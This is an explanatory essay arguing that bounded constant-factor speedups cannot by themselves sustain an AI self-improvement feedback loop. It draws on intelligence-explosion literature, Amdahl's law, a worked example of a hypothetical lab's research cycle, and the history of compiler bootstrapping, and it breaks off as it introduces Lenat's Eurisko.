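# Why bounded constant-factor speedups cannot by themselves sustain a self-improvement feedback loop

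## The claim and the terms it needs

In a self-improvement feedback loop, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help with the research that produces their successors. A better system speeds up the research, which produces a still better system that helps with the next round. AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments. Some researchers think the loop could grow strong enough to keep progress accelerating even without more researchers or computer chips.

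The claim is that constant-factor speedups cannot by themselves sustain a self-improvement feedback loop. A constant-factor speedup makes some part of the research faster by a factor that does not grow with the size of the task or with further work on it. Because there are finitely many parts and each can be sped up only by a finite amount, the total gain is finite, and the acceleration stops once the loop has used it up. New learning methods change how a system learns instead of running the same learning faster, and in principle their total gain has no such limit as long as researchers keep finding more of them. The acceleration from constant-factor speedups can still be large, since ten twofold speedups applied together to the same process make it 1,024 times as fast.

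### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea of such a loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

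The argument shows that the first machine can build a better second one, but not how much better the third will be than the second, or how long it will take to build. An explosion requires each round to make the next one easier by enough to outweigh whatever makes further improvements harder to find. Good did not state this step. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called it the "proportionality thesis", the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and illustrated how it might fail with a series in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Over endless generations, those gains compound to only about 21 percent, so there is no explosion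 even though every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the same problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new thinking power an AI system gets back when it spends its thinking on improving itself. He illustrated it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he was not arguing from the analogy. The reaction involved feedback throughout, but whether it kept growing depended on how strong the feedback was. When each neutron led on average to slightly fewer than one further neutron, the reaction levelled off. At an average of 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down.

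Critics have evidence against proportionality. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites transistor counts, which rose from 3,500 in the best circuits of 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is a factor of about 33 million, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The comparison is suggestive, but it depends on a scale of intelligence, and nobody has agreed on one. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, so it is easier to reason about a quantity with a natural unit.

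Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors speed up the designers, who then produce the next processors sooner. In his terms, a system that does the same thinking faster has not become more intelligent. The claim about constant-factor speedups applies most directly to speed explosions.

### One name for several things

Writers now call Good's process "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), but they disagree about what the term covers. According to a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people say that RSI is happening whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models at all. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others for AI development that runs without people. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the note, also wrote a longer survey, *Definitions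 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). It quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories compounds.

RSI has been under way for years by the loosest of these definitions but has not begun by the strictest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress speeds up as AI improves, with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other input from outside the loop. Full automation is not part of the definition. It also does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because improvements could still get harder to find in a laboratory with no human researchers.

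### Speedups, ceilings and research cycles

A speedup is the time it used to take to get a result divided by the time it takes now. If a training run took ten hours and now takes five, the speedup is 2x. The same ratio can be calculated for cost, by dividing the old cost by the new one.

A ceiling is the largest total speedup that one part of a process can yield. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic numerical operation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 percent efficiency, rewriting it can make it at most twice as fast. A better engineer may reach that limit sooner but cannot exceed it.

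A research cycle is one pass through the feedback loop, in which an AI system helps produce an improvement and the improved system starts the next cycle. The cycle time is how long one cycle takes, including training and testing the new system as well as the thinking that went into it.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If the computation needed falls by half, A doubles. Unlike intelligence, A has a scale on which growth of 50 or 300 percent a year has a clear meaning. A is only one factor in the quality of an AI system, which also depends on how much computation goes into training it.

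Feedback strength, written E, is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1 percent and outside inputs stay fixed. Economists would call this an elasticity. Better algorithms give researchers more capable AI help, which raises E, but researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the corresponding figure is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort.

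### Four meanings of "sustain"

People who ask whether the loop can sustain itself may have any of these in mind:

- Improvement continues at all. New systems are better than old ones, though perhaps by less each year.
- Improvement continues at a steady percentage rate. A doubles, then takes the same time to double again, as the neutrons did in Fermi's pile.
- The percentage rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling comes sooner than the one before.
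- A reaches a singularity, which here is only a property of a growth model: A passes every finite level before some finite date.

The claim concerns two outcomes, a rising rate of improvement and a singularity. Human researchers improved computers for decades without either, and a loop that only helped them keep up a steady pace would not be a counterexample. Economists also distinguish the two outcomes. In a 2019 paper that Cunningham quotes, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones defined a "Type I" growth explosion as one in which growth rates increase without bound but stay finite at every moment, and a "Type II" explosion as one in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

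### Why the dividing line is at 1

The simplest model of the loop is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^E

The left-hand side is the speed at which A increases. The constant k sets the general pace of research, and the exponent E is the feedback strength. Toby Ord uses the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but calls the exponent r. In the three cases below, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, so all three begin at the same speed.

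| Years elapsed | A when E = 0.5 | A when E = 1 | A when E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 11.9 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | no finite value |

After one year the three are hard to tell apart. By the fourth they have nothing in common.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(E−1), so the sign of E − 1 determines whether that rate rises or falls as A grows. With E at 0.5, the growth rate has fallen to a tenth of its starting value by the time A reaches 100. With E at 1, it stays at k. With E at 1.2, it is about two and a half times its starting value when A reaches 100 and is still rising. E has to exceed 1, not just 0, because a larger A needs a proportionally larger yearly addition to keep its percentage growth constant.

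When E is 0.5, the first doubling of A takes about ten months and each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes nearly nineteen years. When E is 1.2, the first doubling takes just under eight months and each later one takes only 0.87 times as long as the one before. Doubling times that shrink by a fixed proportion have a finite sum, even if there are infinitely many of them. Here the sum is exactly five years, which is why the singularity occurs at that point.

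The constant k does not affect which of these patterns occurs. If better tools made everyone's research twice as fast, k would double and every time in the table would halve. The singularity at E = 1.2 would arrive after two and a half years. At E = 0.5 growth would still fade, but sooner. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, obtains the same result from a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, more computing power or more researchers can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies its own gains. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that E exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation puts the feedback at AI laboratories below the dividing line for now, though strengthening.

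The equation makes the loop look stronger than it is by treating feedback as instantaneous. Real research cycles take time, and Ord shows that this matters a great deal for singularities. If every cycle takes at least, say, a day, then only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however large the gains. A singularity requires cycle times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. For example, cycles of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would fit into two years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycle times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He also doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity; the singularity marks a date before which something outside the model must take over. But a loop with a fixed cycle time can still grow faster than any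 exponential, so the difficulty with singularities is no argument against a rising growth rate, and the claim about speedups needs a different argument.

Those grounds lie in the assumption that E stays constant. The table uses E = 1.2 at both A = 3 and A = 300 million. E cannot stay constant in a loop that runs on capped speedups. It may well exceed 1 while plenty of speedups remain, but it must fall as each part of the process nears its ceiling, because further increases in AI ability then add less and less speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) defines an explosion as requiring the growth rate to keep rising as A increases without limit, which excludes a temporary rise.

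Burtsev's model gives a rough picture of how a spurt ends. It assumes that a given research approach has a finite frontier and that progress gets harder as a system nears it. In his reference case, the difficulty term is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier, and 20 at nine-tenths of the way. If the feedback has a constant strength of 5 on the same scale, a number chosen only for illustration, the loop amplifies its own gains until the system is 60 percent of the way to the frontier. After that, the gains weaken from cycle to cycle. Stronger feedback would move the turning point closer to the frontier, but no finite strength would remove it. Burtsev adds that a major architectural or scientific advance could push the frontier outwards, which running the same method faster cannot do. For speedups with known ceilings, the limit can be found without assuming a frontier, by multiplying the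 ceilings together.

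## A research cycle with four capped speedups

Multiplying the ceilings gives the right limit only when every speedup acts on the same task. A research cycle contains several tasks, and speeding up one leaves the others as slow as before, so the total speedup is much smaller than the product of the ceilings.

Take an imaginary AI laboratory that needs 100 days to get from one system to the next. It spends 40 of those days training the new system, 25 writing code, 15 preparing data and 20 waiting for outside organisations to check the result. Each cycle raises A by 10 percent. The laboratory uses that gain to train a better system in the same time, and the better system helps it work faster in the next cycle. The claim about constant-factor speedups follows from three premises:

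- The process has finitely many parts.
- Each part has a ceiling.
- Speedups change only the pace of research, not what it can find. In this laboratory a cycle raises A by 10 percent whether it takes 100 days or 40.

The ceilings in the example are hypothetical:

| Part of the cycle | Days at the start | Ceiling | Days at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 4x | 10 |
| Coding | 25 | 50x | 0.5 |
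| Data preparation | 15 | 10x | 1.5 |
| Outside checks | 20 | 1x | 20 |
| Whole cycle | 100 | 3.1x | 32 |

Training has a ceiling of 4x because better kernels can double its speed, and a number format with fewer bits can double it again by letting a chip do more calculations per second. These speedups multiply because both act on the same 40 days, which fall to 20 and then to 10. The times of successive parts of the cycle add, so the ceilings of different parts don't multiply in the same way. With all four parts at their ceilings, the cycle becomes only 3.1 times as fast, because the checks still take 20 days and now make up most of it. Multiplying the four ceilings would incorrectly give a speedup of 2,000x.

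### Amdahl's law

There is a general formula for the effect of speeding up one part of a process. Suppose that the part takes up a fraction f of the old time and becomes s times as fast. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the rest of the work still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/s. The total speedup, S, is therefore:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Coding takes up a quarter of the cycle, so f is 0.25. Making coding 5 times as fast makes the whole cycle 1.25 times as fast. Making it another 10 times as fast, which brings it to its ceiling, raises the overall speedup S only to 1.32x. Even if coding took no time, S would be 1.33x, the limit set by 1/(1 − f). For the same reason, a much faster kernel may barely shorten the training of a large model such as Google's Gemini if that kernel accounts for little of the training time.

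Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the idea that faster computing would come from connecting many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs were "housekeeping", which managed data and apparently had to run in sequence. He thought that a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that the computer could become only five to seven times as fast, however many processors handled the remaining work. Halving the share to 20 percent gives the limit of five, since 1/0.2 is 5. His paper contains no equations, and the formula came later.

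When several parts speed up at once, S is one divided by the sum of f/s over all the parts. For the four parts of the research cycle, the sum is 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.015 + 0.2 = 0.32, so S is 1/0.32 = 3.125.

Speedups to different parts also make each other more valuable. On its own, the 4x speedup to training shortens the cycle from 100 days to 70, a total speedup of 1.43x. If coding and data preparation have already reached their maximum speedups, the cycle takes 62 days, and the same improvement to training shortens it to 32, a speedup of 1.94x. This can make progress look self-reinforcing for a while.

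Speeding up any one part still helps less as that part gets faster. A 1 percent speedup to coding speeds up the whole cycle by roughly 1 percent times coding's share of the current cycle time, which falls from 25 percent at the start to under 2 percent at the end. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result for two algorithms whose computing requirements are added together. Once one is far more efficient than the other, improving it further barely reduces the total, and progress stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other algorithm.

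### The path from 1.4x to 3.0x a year

The path of growth depends on how quickly the laboratory finds the speedups. Suppose each new system doubles the speed of every part that has not yet reached its ceiling. The last column of this table shows how much A would grow in a year if every cycle took as long as the one in that row.

| Cycle | Training | Coding | Data | Checks | Total days | Yearly growth in A |
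|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 100 | 1.4x |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 60 | 1.8x |
| 3 | 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 20 | 40 | 2.4x |
| 4 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 20 | 35 | 2.7x |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 20 | 33.1 | 2.9x |
| 6 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 20 | 32.3 | 2.9x |
| 7 and later | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 32 | 3.0x |

At 100 days per cycle, 3.65 cycles fit into a year, and growth of 1.1x per cycle compounds to about 1.4x per year. At 32 days, 11.4 cycles fit, and annual growth is about 3.0x. From the seventh cycle, which begins around day 300, the growth rate is constant.

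This is not apparent from the early cycles. Between the first and second cycles, the feedback strength E is about 6.4, far above the dividing line of 1. The second cycle takes 60 percent as long as the first, and if every later cycle shortened by the same ratio, infinitely many would fit into 250 days. A forecaster extending this trend would predict a singularity on day 250. On that day the laboratory is partway through its fifth cycle, and its growth rate has nearly stopped rising. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth curve.

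From the seventh cycle on, E is exactly 1. It falls no lower because of the generous assumption that every cycle yields another 10 percent. If discoveries got harder to make, E would fall below 1 and growth would slow.

Although the pace converges, A keeps growing. Ten years at the original pace would multiply A by about 32, and ten years at the final pace by about 53,000. Ord ends his paper with a warning about this kind of case. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a laboratory would make a decade of progress every year. That would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even though the growth curve would keep the same shape.

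The ceilings might also be very high, even though they are finite. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Even the low end is a millionfold gain, though constant-factor speedups would supply only some of that.

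### The general argument

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Let the parts of a cycle take t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ days at the start, and let their ceilings be c₁, c₂, ..., cₙ. The shortest possible cycle then takes

T_min = t₁/c₁ + t₂/c₂ + ... + tₙ/cₙ

days, which is more than zero. Speedups cannot push the cycle time below T_min, and by the third premise they do not change the gain from each cycle. If that gain is a fraction g, yearly growth can never exceed (1 + g) to the power of 365/T_min.

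A growth rate can rise forever without passing such a limit, for example from 2.9x to 2.99x to 2.999x. This technically meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, but the remaining rises add up to a finite amount and soon become too small to notice.

One part with a capped speedup is enough to set a minimum cycle time. If training, coding and data preparation took no time, the laboratory would still wait 20 days for the checks, and its total speedup would be 5x. The cycle time could approach zero only if every part became arbitrarily fast or disappeared. If the laboratory stopped waiting for the checks, the other three parts would still take at least 12 days.

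Physical work gives the clearest reason to think that at least one part has a ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that nobody can speed up work such as chip manufacturing arbitrarily, and that this will dampen self-improvement. Ord points out that feedback loops in AI research vary enormously in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, designing a better way to train models takes months, and redesigning a scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work, can take seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small fraction of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

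Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic about training. It considers a cycle in which AI systems improve the software and then train a new system from scratch. Training a leading model took about three months at the time. By its median estimate, software efficiency has to double five times before software research runs twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the laboratory must also halve the training time, which it can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. Retraining therefore makes acceleration take about 20 percent longer but does not stop it. The slowdown is larger in a simulation that starts with a 100-day training run, where capability goes to infinity after about 16 months, compared with 5 months without retraining.

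The two arguments differ on whether the training speedup is capped. Forethought's model lets training efficiency keep doubling, so training time can fall towards zero. If training took no time in the four-part example, the floor would fall from 32 days to 22 and the total speedup would rise from 3.1x to 4.5x. The checks would still limit the pace, but Forethought's model has no such step.

Forethought also notes that real laboratories keep improving their software while a model trains, so the two steps overlap. When steps overlap, the cycle takes as long as the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Even if all four parts of the example could run at the same time, each cycle would last at least as long as the checks.

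### Endless lists of speedups

Speedups that act on the same piece of work, such as those from kernels and number formats, multiply together, so the number of speedups matters. If researchers could keep finding more of them forever, each with its own ceiling, would the total speedup still be finite?

Whether the total speedup is finite depends on how quickly the individual speedups shrink. Suppose the first makes training faster by a fraction a₁, the second by a₂, and so on, with none of the fractions negative. The total speedup is the product (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)(1 + a₃)..., which is finite exactly when the sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... is finite.

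The proof starts by multiplying out the brackets, which gives 1, each fraction on its own, and products of the fractions, none of which can be negative. The full product is therefore at least 1 plus the sum of the fractions, so it is infinite if the sum is infinite. For each fraction a, 1 + a is at most e to the power of a, where e is about 2.718. This means the full product is at most e to the power of the sum, so it is finite if the sum is finite.

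If the speedups are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the product is 3/2 × 5/4 × 9/8 × .... The speedups sum to 1, so the product must lie between 2 and 2.72, and it is about 2.38. If the speedups are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is 2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × ..., which cancels to n + 1 after n speedups.

| Speedups found | Total when each is half the last | Total when speedup number i is 1/i |
|---|---|---|
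| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.38 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.38 | 1,000,001 |

Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, which compounds to about 21 percent, belongs on the first list. A system on that list can keep improving itself forever without passing a fixed level. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving."

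Researchers cannot always tell from past speedups whether the list they are working through has a finite or an infinite product. If speedup number i is 1/i to the power of 1.01, the sum is finite, at about 101, so the product is too. Yet the thousandth speedup on that list is only 7 percent smaller than the thousandth on the list of 1/i, whose product is infinite. It is safer to argue from a known ceiling, such as the fact that no kernel can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity, than from the trend of past gains.

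An endless list for training would also affect only training. The checks would still take 20 days.

### Why a floor under cycle time rules out a singularity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a theorem about feedback loops that work in separate rounds, as research cycles do. A has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The cycle times have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
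- The improvements have an unbounded sum, so that A would eventually pass every level if the cycles continued forever.

If the cycle times have an infinite sum, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the improvements have a finite sum, A stays below some fixed level no matter how many cycles finish. If the cycle times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

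Doing extremely well on one condition cannot make up for narrowly failing the other. Ord gives two examples. In the first, cycle n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, so A soon becomes astronomically large. There is still no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum. If the unit is a year, about 12,000 cycles finish in the first ten years, and by then a cycle takes about 43 minutes. In the second example, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does reach a singularity, although it takes about a century if the unit is again a year.

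Capped speedups fail the Zeno condition because if every cycle takes at least 32 days, infinitely many cycles take infinite time. This argument doesn't depend on the third premise, so a singularity is impossible even if each cycle yields far more findings than the last.

Burtsev finds a related limit on how fast a loop can amplify its own gains. In his model, gains grow from cycle to cycle when R, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, is above 1. However much research the laboratory does at once, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R in the time an improvement takes to go around the loop. If R is 1.5 and that delay is 100 days, the gain takes at least 171 days to double. Shortening the delay to 32 days reduces this minimum to 55 days, and only a shorter delay or a larger R could reduce it further.

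### Acceleration without a singularity

Growth can still be faster than exponential under such a floor, as long as each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after.

The effect would be large even with the cycle time fixed at the laboratory's minimum of 32 days. If the gains were 10 percent, 20 percent, 30 percent and so on, the first eleven cycles, which take a little under a year, would multiply A by about 141, and the next eleven would multiply it by about 51,500. All the acceleration would come from the growing gain per cycle.

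The third premise, that speedups change only the pace of research, rules this out. A faster cycle brings the next 10 percent sooner but does not turn it into 20 percent. Once the cycle time stops falling, the growth rate stops rising. Ord considers a path of this kind quite plausible. He describes exponential growth at the speed of human research, then rising growth rates as AI shortens the cycle, then a faster exponential once the cycle can get no shorter, and finally a leveling off as A nears some limit. The four-part example follows the same path but lacks the last stage because it puts no limit on A.

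### What denying each premise would mean

Anyone who denies that the process has finitely many parts is claiming that researchers will keep finding new things to improve and that the gains will not shrink too quickly. Amdahl conceded that computer designers had overcome one obstacle after another, even though it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. In AI, new learning methods are the most important candidates for further improvement, because a method such as the transformer can replace parts of the process, along with the caps on their speedups.

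Denying that each part has a ceiling means believing that some speedups keep growing, either with further work or with the size of the task. The claim does not cover these because they are not constant-factor speedups. They would also have to apply to every part of the cycle that cannot be removed, including any that depend on physical work or on people outside the laboratory.

A well-known precedent counts against the premise about pace. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups between 1,016 and 1,021 for three physics programs that he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law predicts speedups of about 110 to 200. The law is correct, but it assumes that the problem stays the same size. Gustafson observed that scientists with a faster computer usually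 run a more detailed simulation in the same time, and that many processors can share most of the extra work. His figures compare the parallel computer's time with the time a single processor would have needed for the larger problem.

An AI laboratory could likewise keep its 100-day cycle and use faster training to run more experiments, which might find more than a 10 percent improvement. It could also run more AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of such a loop, in which AI has fully automated AI research. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. But running more experiments or researchers is not enough to make acceleration last. A 4x training speedup allows at most four times as many training experiments, so the gain per cycle can keep rising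 only if those experiments lead to improvements that have no ceilings of their own.

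## Compilers that compile themselves, and Eurisko

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into the instructions a processor runs. An optimizing compiler also tries to find faster instructions that give the same results. For example, it may drop a calculation whose result the program never uses, or keep a number in the processor instead of fetching it from memory every time.

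A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often write one in the language it translates so that it can compile its own source code. If it makes other programs faster, it should make itself faster too. But when the faster compiler compiles that source code again, it produces the same program, so repeating the process gives no further speedup.

### Why the second pass adds nothing

GCC, a widely used free compiler, goes through this process in its standard build. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its manual, the default is a "three-stage bootstrap", which compiles the same source code three times:

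| Build | Compiler that does the translating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | The one already on the machine | GCC, as fast as the old compiler can make it |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | GCC, as fast as GCC can make it |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | The same program as stage 2 |

Suppose the old compiler is bad at optimizing. Stage 1 then runs slowly, but it still follows GCC's source code, so it optimizes other programs as well as any copy of GCC does. When stage 1 compiles GCC, it produces stage 2, a fast compiler that does what stage 1 does in less time. Given the same source code, stage 2 must produce the same instructions, so stage 3 is identical to stage 2, and every later stage would be too. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, meaning something that a process returns unchanged.

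GCC's developers use the fixed point as a test. The build system can compare the files from stages 2 and 3, which should match. A mismatch indicates a fault rather than further progress. According to an older copy of GCC's installation manual, it normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, and users should report it as a potentially serious bug.

Even if stage 2 ran a thousand times as fast as stage 1, stage 3 would still be the same program as stage 2. A compiler is designed so that its speed affects only how long compilation takes, whereas it was an assumption that speedups in the imaginary laboratory change only the pace of research.

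A compiler that searches for optimizations until it reaches a time limit is an exception, because a faster copy can search further before the limit. But if the extra search finds less each time, the gains can still add up to a small total, as in Chalmers's series.

### How much a compiler gains

The one-off gain can be large. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) measured how much compiler optimization sped up standard test programs. One of them, GCC, ran 2.8 times as fast with optimization. The workstation manufacturer's compiler did the optimizing, so this is only a guide to what GCC would gain from compiling itself.

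Developers can get more speed with profile feedback. They run the compiler on sample code, record which parts of the compiler run the most, and then compile it again using that record. A GCC manual, quoted by Simons (2003) in a request to the developers of Gentoo Linux, put the gain at about 7 percent when compiling C programs. According to the documentation of LLVM, the project that develops the Clang compiler, Clang users report that profile feedback reduces compile time by 20 percent, a speedup of 1.25x.

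*BOLT* (2018) describes a tool that rearranges a compiled program so that its most-used instructions sit close together, where the processor can fetch them quickly. The tool made Clang 15 percent faster, on top of the gains from profile feedback and whole-program optimization. It made GCC 7.45 percent faster, on top of the gains from profile feedback.

Multiplying 2.8x by 1.25x and 1.15x gives about 4x. The figures come from different compilers and the gains may overlap, so the product is only a rough estimate of the combined speedup from these methods.

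*Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster*, a post by the programmer peter0x44, describes rebuilding GCC 16.1 using profile feedback and settings for his laptop's processor. The build took 72 minutes. A daily.dev summary of the post reports improvements in compile time of 12 to 24 percent over Arch Linux's version. At that rate, it takes roughly five to ten hours of compiling to save the time spent on the rebuild.

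Repeating the process would produce little or no further speedup. A profile depends on the compiler's logic and the sample code, and neither has changed, so a second round would record much the same profile as the first.

### One bond or reinvested interest

Yudkowsky discussed compilers in a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, after he and his readers got stuck on what "recursion" meant. He imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it until he is persuaded to invest. The friend buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He now has $100,500 a year to spend and believes he has discovered the power of recursion, because he used his earnings to raise his earnings.

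The friend's income has gone up once and will not go up again. By contrast, if an investor starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest in more bonds, her holdings grow by 4 percent a year and reach about $711,000 after 50 years. Yudkowsky compares a compiler that optimizes itself to the single bond, because it speeds itself up once and makes no further improvements.

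He also suggested telling the two apart by giving each person some extra money and seeing what happens to their earnings. A $10,000 windfall doesn't change the long-term earnings of someone who spends it, but it permanently raises the earnings of someone who invests half of any money they find. GCC's bootstrap is much the same test, because the stage 2 compiler runs faster than stage 1 but produces identical output.

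Even reinvested interest is too weak for an intelligence explosion, because a fixed interest rate corresponds to a feedback strength E of exactly 1. For an explosion, the rate would have to rise as the investor got richer.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that calling something "recursive" does not settle which growth equation it follows. If the word means accelerating growth, then people still have to show that a given system is recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, they still have to show that the loop accelerates, and some such loops don't. Yudkowsky replied with a definition. Take a process whose output depends on time, y = F(t), and make its speed depend on its own output instead:

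dy/dt = F(y)

Hanson answered that it was still an open question which AI systems would behave like this. The definition does not settle the important part, which is whether the feedback strength is above or below 1. If F(y) can never exceed some ceiling, y can grow no faster than linearly. Yudkowsky accepted that recursion in his sense need not lead to an explosion, and said self-optimizing compilers don't take off because their F is flat or bounded. Hanson's objection therefore matters for AI systems, whose F nobody knows, but it does not change the conclusion about compilers.

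Tim Tyler, another commenter, disagreed about where the loop begins and ends. Yudkowsky had described him as thinking that progress in computer chips is already recursive because engineers design chips on computers. Tyler denied having said exactly that but was willing to defend a similar view. He argued that each generation of technology speeds up progress toward the next, and that culture and machines keep adding to what people can do. On this view, studying a compiler on its own is misleading because people use compilers to write better compilers, and they are not stuck at the fixed point because they change the source code.

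### Compilers with people in the loop

The history of compilers gives some idea of how strong this larger loop has been. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed a deliberately unflattering counterpart to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Proebsting's Law is that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He got this figure by assuming that optimization made programs about four times as fast and that researchers had been working on it for about 36 years.

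Scott tested the first assumption. On average, optimization made ordinary programs 3.3 times as fast and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, that is about 2.8 and 4.9 percent a year, compared with about 60 percent a year from better hardware. The comparison slightly understates the contribution of compilers, because even with optimization switched off, a modern compiler uses some techniques for producing good code. Counting from the mid-1960s raises the figure for ordinary programs only to 3.6 percent.

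The 2022 blog post *On Proebsting's Law*, which has the same title as Scott's paper, compared two versions of LLVM released about ten years apart. On one library of graphics code, the newer version mostly produced programs that ran 10 to 20 percent faster, while Proebsting's Law predicts about 50 percent. The test was informal, and its author had already tuned the code carefully by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

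The newer version also took 2.2 times as long to compile the library at the usual optimization settings. Clang is written in C++, one of the languages it compiles, so better optimization can speed up Clang itself. But a 20 percent speedup would still leave it taking about 1.8 times as long as the older version. Its developers had improved its optimization by making it do more work, which slowed it down by more than its own optimizations could plausibly recover.

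None of this refutes Tyler, who was talking about technology as a whole. Compilers also help people in ways that running speed doesn't measure. Proebsting suggested that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive. Bill Pugh, another computer scientist, pointed out that optimization can do this too, by making convenient language features fast enough to use. With that help, people may write a new kind of program, which no amount of recompiling would produce.

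### A program that could change its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that could find new methods without a person having to rewrite it. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It rediscovered many known concepts but eventually failed. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed the failure to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up.

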